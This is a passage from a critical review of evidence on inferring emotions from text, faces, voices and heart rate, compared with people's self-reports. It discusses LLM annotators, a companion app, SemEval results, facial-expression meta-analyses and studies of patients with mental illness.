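The models beat the similar annotators only on recall. They found more of the emotions that authors reported, but their labels were no more likely to be right. The models sometimes confused similar emotions, such as joy and excitement. Merging the 28 categories into seven broad groups removed those errors but raised the models' F1 only to 0.54.

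Annotators did best when a post named its emotion, with words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts such as one introducing a pet dove. Its author had labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no difference. The models voted unanimously on 84% of decisions, compared with 70% for the human annotators, but agreement between models was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

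The writers labelled the emotion their posts expressed rather than the emotion they felt, and readers in Bagdon and colleagues' study did worse when the two differed. Some posts were up to a year old, so their writers were judging them from memory. The models date from around 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### When the writer reports no emotion

Writers in the same study marked about 46 of their posts (6.3%) as neutral, but the models' majority vote was neutral for only one (0.1%). Many of the worst mismatches were posts with emotional language that their writers had marked as neutral. An app with this tendency would regularly attribute emotions to users who report none.

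In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) compared the emotions people reported feeling in conversations with the emotions annotators labelled. In this Wizard of Oz experiment, 179 participants wrote to what they believed was an automated customer-service agent, while hidden human operators steered each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. Participants later reread their first conversation and labelled their own emotions. Their labels differed notably from the annotators', and matched them best for neutral, gratitude and anger.

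Neutral was therefore among the best-matched labels in this study but among the worst in Li and colleagues'. This is probably because most customer-service messages really are neutral, whereas people tend to post on social media when they have something to express. A therapy app receives both kinds of message, so its accuracy on requests to move an appointment would be a poor guide to its accuracy on messages like "I'm fine, just tired".

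### Two weeks with a companion app

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested inference with a much newer model, under conditions close to those of a real app. Nineteen adults, none in psychological or psychiatric treatment, used a companion called PAIR for 14 days. In each of 1,093 sessions, a user described an event and rated their own valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 9. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the same three ratings from the description, and users rated themselves without seeing its estimates.

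| | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| Dominance | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| Arousal | 0.24 | 1.7 |

For valence, this was much better than looking up words in the NRC-VAD lexicon, which gave a correlation of 0.32. The lexicon's correlation for arousal was only 0.02. PAIR's arousal estimates were poor even when the researchers reduced them to "higher" or "lower", with a kappa of 0.15. When users spoke, PAIR worked from transcripts, so it couldn't use their tone of voice, which might have helped.

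In interviews, eight of the 19 users described times when PAIR had recognised the general direction of a feeling but misjudged its strength. "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad," one explained. Another softened her wording so that PAIR would not exaggerate her feelings, and a third learned to state her feelings more explicitly because PAIR's first interpretations seemed flat. Such changes in wording can change a score even when the user's mood has not changed.

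PAIR estimated each user's state again after the conversation, and its arousal estimates were 1.1 points too low on average, compared with 0.1 before. Users reported that their arousal had risen by about 0.3 points, so PAIR's estimates must have fallen by roughly 0.6. A developer who relied on them would have concluded that the conversations calmed users on average, contrary to what users reported. Users who began a session anxious did report calming down.

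These errors would not have shown up in user satisfaction. Users rated how well PAIR understood them at 5.5 out of 7 on average, and the ratings were almost unrelated to the size of its numerical errors (correlations of −0.01 for valence, 0.03 for arousal and 0.10 for dominance). Users never saw the numbers, and they said they felt understood when PAIR asked about their situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice.

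### Telling people apart or tracking one person

PAIR's correlation of 0.67 for valence pools all the sessions, so it mixes two abilities. One is telling which users generally feel better than others. The other is telling when a particular user feels better than usual. Suppose two users rate their valence from 1 to 9 on three days, and an app estimates it:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Average |
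|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's rating | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| App's score for Anna | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Ben's rating | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| App's score for Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The app gets both averages exactly right, and the correlation across all six pairs of numbers is 0.71. But Anna and Ben both felt better each day, while the app recorded a decline for both. The correlation within each person is −1. These scores would correctly show that Ben was less happy than Anna, but a mood tracker that used them would warn that both were getting worse when they were improving.

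*From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the two abilities separately. For up to 90 days, 238 people from a World Trade Center health programme recorded video diaries and completed a daily questionnaire about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). A model predicted each day's symptom severity from that day's transcript. The between-person figures below compare people's average predictions with their average severity. The within-person figures compare each person's daily predictions with their daily severity, then average the results across people.

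| Correlation when tested on | All entries pooled | Between people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Later days from the same people | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Later days from new people | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

For people whose earlier diaries were in the training data, the pooled correlation of 0.66 is almost the same as PAIR's for valence. Most of it came from differences in how severe each person's symptoms usually were. The model predicted day-to-day changes only weakly, and hardly better than it did for people whose diaries were not in the training data. PTSD severity is not an emotion, and Ganesan and colleagues used fairly simple models, so the figures for a modern affect score could be quite different. But PAIR also had information about what was usual for each user, including an interview, an example the user had rated, and notes on its past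 errors. Its pooled correlation could therefore also overstate how well it follows changes within a person.

Ganesan and colleagues also showed how a common way of testing can hide failure on new users. Using diaries from 20 people, they first shuffled all the entries and held some back for testing, so the same people appeared in both the training and test data. The model's average error was 0.52 points on the five-point severity scale, compared with 0.66 for always guessing the training average. On people who were not in the training data, the model did worse than that constant guess, with an error of 0.76 compared with 0.62.

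In SemEval-2026 Task 2, research teams competed to estimate writers' self-rated emotion from text. US service-industry workers answered the question "How are you feeling?" with short essays or lists of feeling words, and rated their own valence from 0 to 4 and arousal from 0 to 2. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that ranked first overall. It used GPT-5, and its estimates correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal.

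The arousal figure is much higher than PAIR's, but the task was easier in two ways. Nearly half of the training texts were lists of feeling words, whereas PAIR's users described events. The system also predicted arousal best for writers whose earlier rated texts it had as examples. One writer listed "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful" but rated their valence as 2, the middle of the scale. Without the writer's history, the model predicted 4. With it, the model correctly predicted 2, but it may have relied more on the writer's habit of answering 2 than on that day's words.

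The competition's main measure combines the between-person and within-person correlations into one number. If both count equally, a result of 0.67 could mean 0.67 for each, or 0.85 between people and 0.34 within them. A developer choosing a model for mood tracking would need the within-person correlation on its own.

In another part of the competition, teams forecast how a writer's ratings would change by the next entry. Hryhoryeva and colleagues again ranked first. Their best models used past ratings and a learned summary of each writer, but not the text, and reached correlations of 0.68 for both valence and arousal. The organisers' baseline, which used only the latest rating, reached 0.62 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Adding the text to that baseline lowered the correlations to 0.43 and 0.41.

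The latest rating predicts mood well because people usually return from an extreme mood to a more ordinary one, and someone who has just chosen 0 cannot go any lower. *One and Only at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Dinh, 2026) also based its short-term forecasts on this return to the average. The test had only 46 cases, so small differences between systems mean little. Forecasting the next mood is also harder than recognising a change once the user has written about it. Still, a few of the user's own ratings may help an app predict a bad day better than their messages would.

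### Negative words and depression

Unlike mood tracking, screening for depression requires comparisons between people. In *Fabla*, Kaplan, Arconada Alvarez and colleagues (2025) tested whether students with more symptoms of depression used different words in their diaries. The 87 students completed a depression questionnaire, then kept a spoken diary for six days and a typed one for another six, in random order. A program counted how often they used certain types of word.

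| Correlation with depression score | Spoken diary | Typed diary |
|---|---|---|
| "I", "me" and "my" | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Negative emotion words | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Negative tone | 0.28 | −0.08 |

The three correlations for spoken diaries were statistically significant when tested individually. But the researchers made 36 comparisons between questionnaire scores and types of word. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of those would look significant by chance even if no links existed. None of the three correlations remained significant after a correction for this.

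Although the study was small, the links may well be real, because earlier research has found them too. They would still be of little use for screening individuals, because a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in depression scores.

The way students recorded their diaries also affected the counts. Negative emotion words made up 1.4% of typed entries but 0.8% of spoken ones. An app that counted such words could record an improvement in mood when a user had just switched from typing to talking.

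### Is self-report a good enough standard?

These comparisons treat the writer's report as correct, but when an app and a user disagree, the app could be right. A developer could object that people are often wrong about their own feelings, and some evidence supports this. Li and colleagues judged that 9.2% of writers' labels had no reasonable connection to the post. Hryhoryeva and colleagues found that some writers gave identical ratings every time. Feldman's results suggest that people pay little attention to arousal when they report a mood, and people with alexithymia have difficulty identifying their feelings.

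Random mistakes in self-reports do lower the correlations, but the size of this effect has a limit. The reliability of a rating can be expressed as the share of its variation that is not random error. Even a perfect measure of the feeling could then correlate with the rating at no more than

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the rating)

If half of the variation in users' arousal ratings were random error, the highest correlation any method could be expected to reach with those ratings would be 0.71. PAIR's correlation of 0.24 would rise to about 0.34 with error-free ratings, which is still weak. Careless or inconsistent ratings therefore can't explain most of PAIR's poor performance on arousal.

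Systematic mistakes in self-reports are harder to deal with. A user may hide distress out of shame, or may not have noticed how low they have become. Self-report is still the best access anyone has to a feeling, because the user knows about their thoughts, their sleep and what happened that morning, while the app has only what they wrote. Li and colleagues kept the doubtful labels in their analysis because no outsider can check whether a label reflects what the writer felt.

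Psychologists deal with imperfect measures by comparing several of them. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced a way to test convergent and discriminant validity together by measuring more than one trait with more than one method. Kaplan and colleagues used a simple form of this approach. A text-based sadness score should agree more closely with a questionnaire or interview about sadness than with a text-based anxiety score. If it doesn't, it may mainly reflect how the person writes.

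Suppose a user reports feeling fine for two weeks while the app's valence score falls. Poor sleep and a partner's report that the user has stopped seeing friends would be independent reasons to take the score seriously.

An app can also ask users how they feel. Those who are willing and able to answer can give a rating in a few seconds, and inference from their messages can at best approximate that rating. Inference is more useful for users who can't or won't answer, but developers can't check their scores against self-report, so they would need other evidence before relying on the scores.

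## What tests with faces, voices and bodily signals show

A user who types "I'm fine, just tired" may look miserable, speak in a flat voice or have a racing heart. Developers hope signals like these can reveal feelings that users can't or won't describe. Cameras, microphones and watches can measure the signals fairly well, but there is much less evidence that the measurements identify a person's emotion. Many of the best accuracy figures come from tests on people who were acting.

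### How often a face matches a feeling

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on whether faces reveal the six emotions on Ekman's list. People commonly associate each emotion with a particular face, such as a scowl for anger. A program can infer anger from a scowl only if angry people usually scowl and people who are not angry rarely do. The review calls the first condition reliability, a word that elsewhere means the consistency of a score, and the second specificity. Both must hold across situations and cultures, and researchers need an independent way to know that a person is angry.

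To assess how reliably people make the predicted face when they feel an emotion, Barrett and colleagues used a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covering 47 studies and 3,599 people. On average, people made the predicted face in 19% of emotional episodes, with a range from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. In studies that measured the strength of both the expression and the emotion, the two correlated at 0.32. These results are mostly better than chance, but in most episodes people did not make the predicted face.

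Specificity is harder to judge because most studies don't report how often a face appears without its emotion. The missing figure matters a great deal. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are concentrating. Suppose an app watches a user for 1,000 moments, and the user is angry in 100 of them and scowls in 5% of the rest:

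probability of anger given a scowl = 25 ÷ (25 + 45) = 0.36

Even if the app detected scowls perfectly, it would be wrong about nearly two-thirds of them and would miss 75 of the 100 angry moments.

Smiles show the same problem. Psychologists have long treated the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of genuine happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second smiled this way. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than self-reported happiness did.

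Jealousy, envy and regret appear to lack a distinctive facial expression, according to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, which says that pride and shame show in the body instead. It argues that an expression evolves only when showing the emotion to others brings more benefits than drawbacks. A camera pointed at the face could therefore miss shame and regret, which are common subjects in therapy.

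### Two readings of the same correlation

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is a newer version of the meta-analysis. The average effect for an emotion occurring with its full predicted expression was 0.13, rising to 0.23 when partial expressions were also counted, such as a smile without the wrinkles around the eyes. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions.

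A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals (2023)*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. It pointed out that the association was up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and that it exceeded 76% of the results of earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. It also objected to some of Durán and Fernández-Dols's choices about which studies to include. For example, they left studies of amusement out of their main analysis of happiness, and excluded studies that compared the same person's expressions and emotions at different times. The reply argues that including such studies would have made the association stronger.

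The objection about comparisons within one person is important for mood tracking. People differ in how much they move their faces, so a program might follow one person's changes better than it compares two people. But the rest of the disagreement is largely about what counts as a big effect. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected, which is what a theory of emotion needs. An app needs to be right about one user, and 0.30 is poor for that. If happiness and smiling both follow a bell curve, the chance that the happier-looking of two people is actually the happier one is

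0.5 + arcsin(0.30) ÷ π = 0.60

Tossing a coin would give 0.50.

Predictions seem much more accurate for averages over many people than for individuals. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports a large experiment in which people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 videos. Their facial movements predicted, with "remarkable accuracy", the average feelings each video produced. Individuals varied widely, however, partly because they felt different things about the same video. A film studio could use such a method to find out which scenes make audiences sad, but a therapy app has to judge how one person feels.

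### Why acted emotions are easier

When researchers tell an actor to look sad, they can easily label the video "sad" and check whether a program gives it the same label. But the actor is trying to communicate an emotion, whereas someone who feels one may be hiding it, thinking about something else or not moving their face.

Barrett and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked students from Canada and Gabon to make faces that would let friends easily understand what they felt. The students practised in front of a mirror. People in such studies draw on their beliefs about what sadness or anger looks like, and their poses match the predicted faces more often than spontaneous expressions do. A program trained on posed faces learns the same stereotypes, so testing it on more posed faces will overstate how well it reads spontaneous expressions.

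Keinert, Pistrosch and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition of 16 Distinct Emotions From Smartphone Videos*, cite a direct comparison by Krumhuber and colleagues, who tested people and a commercial program called FACET:

| | Posed expressions recognised | Spontaneous expressions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| FACET | 69.8% | 45.5% |
| Human observers | 62.0% | 39.4% |

The program did better than the human observers on posed expressions, but its accuracy fell by about a third on spontaneous ones. In other comparisons, people have done as well as software or better. Keinert and colleagues report that *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) found people better than software at identifying what the people in the videos had reported feeling, though accuracy was low overall.

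Professional actors don't use a standard set of facial expressions for emotions either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios instead of single emotion words. Among 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers also judged the photographs differently when they could read the scenarios. An app that analyses only a face lacks this context.

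In everyday video, programs can also misidentify the facial movements from which they infer emotion. Programs that detect movements such as a raised brow agree with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. Barrett and colleagues report that in a 2017 competition with less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83% and F1 below 0.65. Newer programs probably detect movements better, but even perfect detection of a frown would not show whether the person was sad.

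### Forty people making faces at a webcam

The Kokoro Sensor is a commercial program from the Japanese company CAC that classifies faces as positive, neutral or negative. *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor* (Amano, 2026) tested it on 40 healthy Japanese adults aged 18 to 30, who were told to look neutral, happy and unhappy for 30 seconds each. The program classified every frame, and the most common classification became the result for the whole recording.

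| | Kappa with the instructed expression | Kappa between two sessions 30 minutes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or neutral | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative or neutral | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| All three categories | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The program was good at recognising a deliberate smile, but barely better than chance at telling an unhappy face from a neutral one. The plausible values of kappa for unhappy versus neutral faces ran from −0.07 to 0.37, a range that includes zero, the score expected by chance. For comparison, a program that recognised all 40 neutral faces but only 6 of 40 unhappy ones would get a kappa of 0.15. Missing unhappy faces is the worse mistake for a mental-health app, since the program would record many distressed users as neutral.

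Amano also asked the participants and a researcher whether the program's results matched the expressions. Participants agreed for 85% of the negative recordings and the researcher for 70%. These ratings are hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.15, possibly because people tend to accept a program's answer once they have seen it. If so, asking users "Did we get that right?" would make an app seem more accurate than it is. Asking how they feel before showing them a score would be safer.

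The conditions were also easier than those in a mental-health app. Amano excluded people with a psychiatric disorder, insomnia or current symptoms of a stress-related condition, and participants practised each expression first. Amano recommends the program only as an aid in clinical settings.

### Sixteen emotions in selfie videos

Keinert and colleagues wanted software for therapy apps that ask people to express emotions as an exercise. They collected 14,412 selfie videos from 63 people, mostly university students, who acted out 16 emotions during stress-reduction training. The four negative emotions were anger, anxiety, disgust and sadness, and the 12 positive ones included pride, relaxation and gratitude. For each emotion, everyone spoke the same German sentence.

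The researchers tested their best model on 3,018 videos of 13 people who were not in the training data. Three psychology students, whom the team had trained on sample videos, judged the same recordings with the sound off.

| | Model | Human observers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Which of 16 emotions | 54.2% | 85.9% |

The model matched people on the simple task but fell far behind them on the detailed one. Its 54.2% is still well above the 6.25% expected from random guessing among 16 emotions. Keinert and colleagues also report accuracies for single emotions, from 59% for disgust to about 90% for anxiety. These are easy to misread because each is the average of the share of that emotion's videos that the model recognised and the share of other videos for which it correctly ruled that emotion out. A model that recognised only 21% of the disgust videos would score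 59% if it correctly ruled out disgust in 97% of the others.

The fixed sentences may also have helped the model. Keinert and colleagues suspect that the human observers recognised the sentences from people's lips and relied on the wording more than on the expressions. The model could have used the same clue, because its input included lip and jaw movements. A user who talks freely would not provide that clue.

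Posed expressions are a reasonable test for the exercise Keinert and colleagues intend, because the app needs to detect whether a user has managed to look proud or calm. The results don't apply to an app that tries to infer what users feel from their faces during ordinary conversation, because a user who successfully acts out "confidence" may not feel confident.

### Faces from real therapy sessions

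*Automated emotion recognition via video-based semantic embeddings* (Diemerling, Kulla and colleagues, 2026) used videos of psychotherapy instead of acted emotions. The team filmed 20 patients at an outpatient clinic in Munich and cut the videos into clips of about half a second. Ten psychology students watched clips and described each patient's emotional state in their own words, so they could write something like "anxious but trying to stay composed" instead of choosing a single label. The team converted each description into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, then trained a model to predict those numbers from the patient's facial movements.

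The model's predictions were closer to the students' descriptions than randomly chosen descriptions were, by almost two standard deviations on average, so the model learned something about how observers describe faces. The comparison can't establish whether the students were right, because it didn't include the patients' own reports. The students also saw only half a second of a face, so they knew far less than the therapist did.

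The test had another weakness. For each prediction, the team left out only the clip the model had to describe, so the model still trained on other clips of the same patient. It could have learned how particular patients look and how students tend to describe them. Ganesan and colleagues' diary study showed that such a test can badly overstate performance on new people. Leaving out all of one patient's clips at a time would give a better estimate of performance on new patients.

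### A voice app for nurses

Unlike the posed-face tests, *Reliability, validity, and correlates of an AI voice emotion recognition app* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares an app's scores with what people report about themselves. The study included 349 nurses at a medical centre in northern Taiwan. The nurses completed questionnaires and, after a shift, each talked for at least a minute about their work or feelings from the previous day. The app analysed features such as pitch and rhythm, and gave anger, fear, happiness and sadness scores that added up to 1.

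| App score | Questionnaire | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Novaco Anger Inventory | 0.42 | 18% |
| Fear | Perceived Stress Scale | 0.41 | 17% |
| Happiness | Oxford Happiness Questionnaire | 0.45 | 20% |
| Sadness | Beck Depression Inventory | 0.47 | 22% |

The last column is each correlation squared. Sadness has the highest correlation of the four, but a straight-line relationship with the app's sadness score accounts for only 22% of the variation in nurses' depression scores. By the same calculation as for smiles, the nurse with the higher sadness score would also have the higher depression score in about 66% of pairs. This correlation is useful for research on groups of nurses, but too weak to decide which nurse needs help.

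The questionnaires also measure different things than the app does. The depression inventory covers symptoms over two weeks, and the happiness questionnaire covers a person's life in general. A nurse can be happy with her life and sound miserable after a bad shift. This mismatch may have lowered the correlations, so they don't show how well the app measures feelings at the moment of recording. The mismatch is greater for fear, because feeling overloaded at work is not the same as being afraid.

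The four correlations are also not independent pieces of evidence. Since the scores must add up to 1, a nurse who gets 0.7 for happiness can get at most 0.3 for all the other emotions combined. A voice feature that only separated cheerful nurses from unhappy ones could therefore produce some correlation with all four questionnaires. A stronger test would be whether the sadness score correlates more strongly with depression than with anger or stress.

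Thirty of the nurses repeated the test three weeks later. Agreement between the two tests ranged from 0.73 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, which Huang and Chang describe as good reliability. With only 30 people, a result of 0.75 is compatible with a true value from about 0.53 to 0.87. High agreement is also odd for a measure of passing emotion, because people's feelings should change over three weeks. The app may be detecting a lasting mood, or it may partly measure how a person always sounds. For example, a nurse with a naturally flat voice could get a high sadness score both times without being sad.

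The app's developers first trained its model on recordings of 24 professional actors, then on 13,075 recordings of Mandarin speakers in Taiwan. Three counselling psychologists labelled the Mandarin recordings, and the developers kept only those on which at least two agreed. This removed the recordings that were hardest to judge, but an app would still have to score voices like these. In independent testing, the model was correct about 70% of the time.

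The Taiwanese company Bamboo Technology developed and funded the model. Huang and Chang state that the company took no part in the research procedures or analysis, but a replication by a team with no connection to it would make the results more convincing.

Huang and Chang conclude that the app could identify emotional changes early, partly because its scores were linked to nurses' health and habits. Some of those links may be due to chance. Huang and Chang compared four emotion scores across 12 background characteristics, such as age, shift and coffee drinking. Two of the 48 comparisons were statistically significant, and about two would be expected by chance. The links with menstrual irregularity were stronger and less likely to be accidental, but a link with a health problem doesn't show which emotion a voice expresses.

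### What a heartbeat can reveal

Sweating and heart rate can be measured objectively and are harder to fake than facial expressions or tone of voice, but the measurements still need interpretation. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) tested whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern. The meta-analysis covered 202 laboratory studies in which researchers provoked emotions in healthy adults, using methods such as films, memories and insults, and measured responses such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and sweating.

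Emotions changed the body, and about 59% of the average bodily responses examined showed an increase. But the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and results for the same emotion often differed substantially between studies. The method used to provoke the emotion explained little of this variation.

In several experiments from the meta-analysis, a watch that recorded a faster heartbeat could not have identified the emotion. In a 1992 study by Hess and colleagues, heart rate rose more during happiness than during anger, with effect sizes of 0.85 and 0.63. In a 1996 study by Sinha and Parsons, fear and anger raised heart rate by almost the same amount, with effect sizes of 0.54 and 0.50. Sadness raised heart rate in one study (0.42) and slightly lowered it in another (−0.10).

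Siegel and colleagues favour the explanation that the body prepares for action. The heart speeds up to supply muscles that are working or may soon have to work. Someone who shouts in anger needs more blood than someone who sits in silent anger, so heart rate can vary within one emotion. It can also be the same in different emotions, because running from a dog takes about as much blood as running to meet a friend. Heart rate may therefore follow arousal to some extent without showing whether a feeling is pleasant or what caused it.

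Defenders of basic emotions usually argue that laboratory emotions are too weak. This is a fair criticism of these experiments, since being insulted by a researcher is not the same as discovering that a partner has been unfaithful. But Barrett and colleagues note that single studies often find patterns that separate emotions, and that these patterns differ from study to study, even when researchers use the same methods and materials. A developer who reports high accuracy on one set of recordings may have found such a pattern, and only a test on new people in a new setting can show whether the pattern recurs.

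In daily life, bodily signals also change for reasons that a laboratory keeps out. Suppose a user's watch records a jump in heart rate from 70 to 105 beats a minute. They may have climbed the stairs, had a strong coffee, received a job offer or started an argument. A motion sensor can help rule out the stairs, but it can't distinguish the job offer from the argument. The app could ask the user what happened. If it stored "anxious" instead, it would be guessing which emotion the user felt, because the watch doesn't measure that.

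### Who gets misread

A program that is accurate on average can still make much larger errors for some groups of people. In the cross-cultural video experiment, facial movements had largely similar meanings in Japan, North America and Europe, but many expressions were subtler in Japan. Suppose a program reports sadness when facial movement passes 0.4 on some scale. Two equally sad users might reach 0.6 and 0.3 because they have learned different habits of expression. The program would report sadness for the first user and record the second as neutral. Collecting more video of the second user wouldn't help, because the program would keep making the same error.

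Culture can also change what an expression means, not just how strong it is. Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, whereas Westerners commonly see it as fear. They also found no studies measuring how people in small, remote societies spontaneously move their faces during emotional events. Claims that expressions are universal therefore depend heavily on how people label photographs.

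The recent tests of apps provide little evidence about differences in error by race, age or disability because their samples were narrow. All 13 people in Keinert and colleagues' test set were White women aged 18 to 24. Amano's participants were all young Japanese adults, and the study excluded people with disorders of the facial nerves or muscles. Facial paralysis and Parkinson's disease can both reduce facial movement, which a program could easily misclassify as a lack of emotion.

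Huang and Chang found no significant differences in the app's average scores between men and women or between age groups. This doesn't show that the app is equally accurate for each group, because an app that gave everyone random sadness scores would also produce similar averages. A proper test would compare how far the app's scores were from people's own reports in each group. The study also included only 51 men and nobody over 45.

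Comparing users' expressions with their own usual ones could reduce some of these errors. A program could learn that one person rarely smiles and treat a small change in their face as meaningful. But it would need to observe the user while they felt normal, and many people start using a mental-health app because they feel unwell. If it learned someone's usual expressions during a depression, it would treat their depressed face as neutral.

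## What happens when emotion inference is applied to people with mental illness

Many tests of emotion inference leave out the people most likely to use a mental-health app. Amano excluded anyone with a psychiatric disorder, and none of PAIR's 19 users was in treatment. *Clustering Analysis of Emotional Expression, Personality Traits, and Psychological Symptoms* (Meng, Li and Sun, 2026) compared the facial expressions of 151 people in Hefei, China, with their answers to a symptom questionnaire, but accepted only people with no current diagnosis or treatment.

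Even among those people, sad faces were a poor guide to depression. A program scored each person's expressions during an interview, and the researchers sorted people into three groups. The first mostly looked happy, the second angry, disgusted or afraid, and the third neutral, sad or surprised. The second group had the highest depression scores, significantly higher than the third, so an app that used sad expressions to find depressed users would have picked the wrong group.

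### How illness changes the signals

Mental illness can alter the speech, expressions and words from which programs infer emotion. People in a depressive episode hesitate more, pause for longer and speak more slowly, according to research that Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) cite in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*. A model trained on healthy speakers could misclassify this slow speech as calm. Depression can also limit facial expression. Khaikin, Tiruvadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Audiovisual Phenotyping for Measuring Communication, Shared Decision-Making, and Trust*, warn that this may affect both how clinicians respond to patients and what emotion software extracts from patients' faces.

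Emotion inference may underestimate distress in people with alexithymia, who have difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings. *Using Digital Phenotypes to Identify Individuals With Alexithymia in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (Meaney, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) summarises studies in which people with more alexithymia used fewer words for emotions, including sadness. In other studies, they reported feeling worse than other people when shown unpleasant material, although their heart rate, sweating and facial muscles reacted the same amount or less. An app that scored such a user's messages and heartbeat could therefore record mild, calm feelings while the user was very distressed. Asking the user would help, but the answer may not be precise.

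Alexithymia is common in some of the conditions that these apps address. Meaney and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people with schizophrenia scored 1.05 standard deviations higher on alexithymia than the comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient would score higher than about 85% of that group. The association with PTSD is similarly large. Landon (2026) reports in *How AI can help with early schizophrenia diagnosis* that the speech of people with schizophrenia also sounds subtly different from that of healthy people. A voice model could therefore mistake a feature of the illness for an emotion.

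These findings are reasons to expect errors, but they don't show how large the errors are. To measure them, researchers would need to run the same program on patients and healthy people and compare its scores with what each group reported feeling.

### Detecting alexithymia in veterans

If a program could detect alexithymia, it could flag when both an app's scores and the user's answers should be treated with caution. Meaney and colleagues tested whether a model could detect it in 96 Australian veterans with probable PTSD. Each veteran described a traumatic event for one minute on video. The model used features of their face, voice and language to predict whether they scored above the cut-off on a standard alexithymia questionnaire, which 64 of them did.

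The results look good until they are compared with a program that simply labels every veteran as alexithymic:

| | Model | Labelling everyone alexithymic |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The published results for the five test groups imply that the model flagged 56 of the 64 veterans with alexithymia, but also 23 of the 32 without it. It classified 65 of the 96 veterans correctly, one more than if it had labelled everyone alexithymic.

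The model did better on another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with a condition than to one without it. The AUC averaged 0.87, where 0.5 is chance, so the model may have ranked people well but used a poor cut-off. However, the AUC fell to 0.55 in one of the five test groups. Such variation isn't surprising, because the model used 148 features to classify only 96 people. Its most important facial feature was how far the mouth was open on average, which Meaney and colleagues think may reflect how much people talked.

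The questionnaire is also an awkward standard, because it relies on people to report their own difficulty with reporting feelings. This weakness is one reason Meaney and colleagues want a method based on behaviour. But a model trained to predict questionnaire scores will tend to reproduce the questionnaire's errors. A stronger test would add an interviewer's assessment, and Meaney and colleagues call for validation on a separate sample.

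### Emotion in psychotherapy transcripts

In *Employing large language models for emotion detection in psychotherapy transcripts*, Lalk, Targan and colleagues (2025) studied 553 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with 124 patients at a clinic in Trier, Germany. Most patients had depression or another mood disorder, an anxiety disorder, or a disorder related to trauma or adjustment. The researchers translated the GoEmotions comments into German and used them to train XLM-RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than those behind current chatbots. The model gave each of the patients' 233,648 sentences a probability for each of 28 categories.

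The model's average kappa of 0.42 measures its agreement with annotators on the translated Reddit comments. Nobody had labelled the emotions in the therapy transcripts, so the study can't show how often the model was right about patients. Even on the Reddit comments, it agreed with annotators much more on gratitude (0.88) than on sadness (0.49), nervousness (0.28) or disappointment (0.17), which would usually be more useful to therapists.

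Lalk and colleagues then tested whether the probabilities could predict how unwell patients were. Before each session, patients rated 11 symptoms, such as hopelessness, panic and poor sleep, from 1 to 4. The researchers averaged each emotion's probability over the session and trained a second model to predict the average symptom rating. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.50, with an average error of 0.57 points.

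A correlation of 0.50 is respectable for a method that uses only the patient's words. It may be somewhat lower for new patients, because each patient contributed 4.5 sessions on average and the paper doesn't mention keeping each patient's sessions together when splitting the data for testing. Ganesan and colleagues' diary study showed how much this can affect results.

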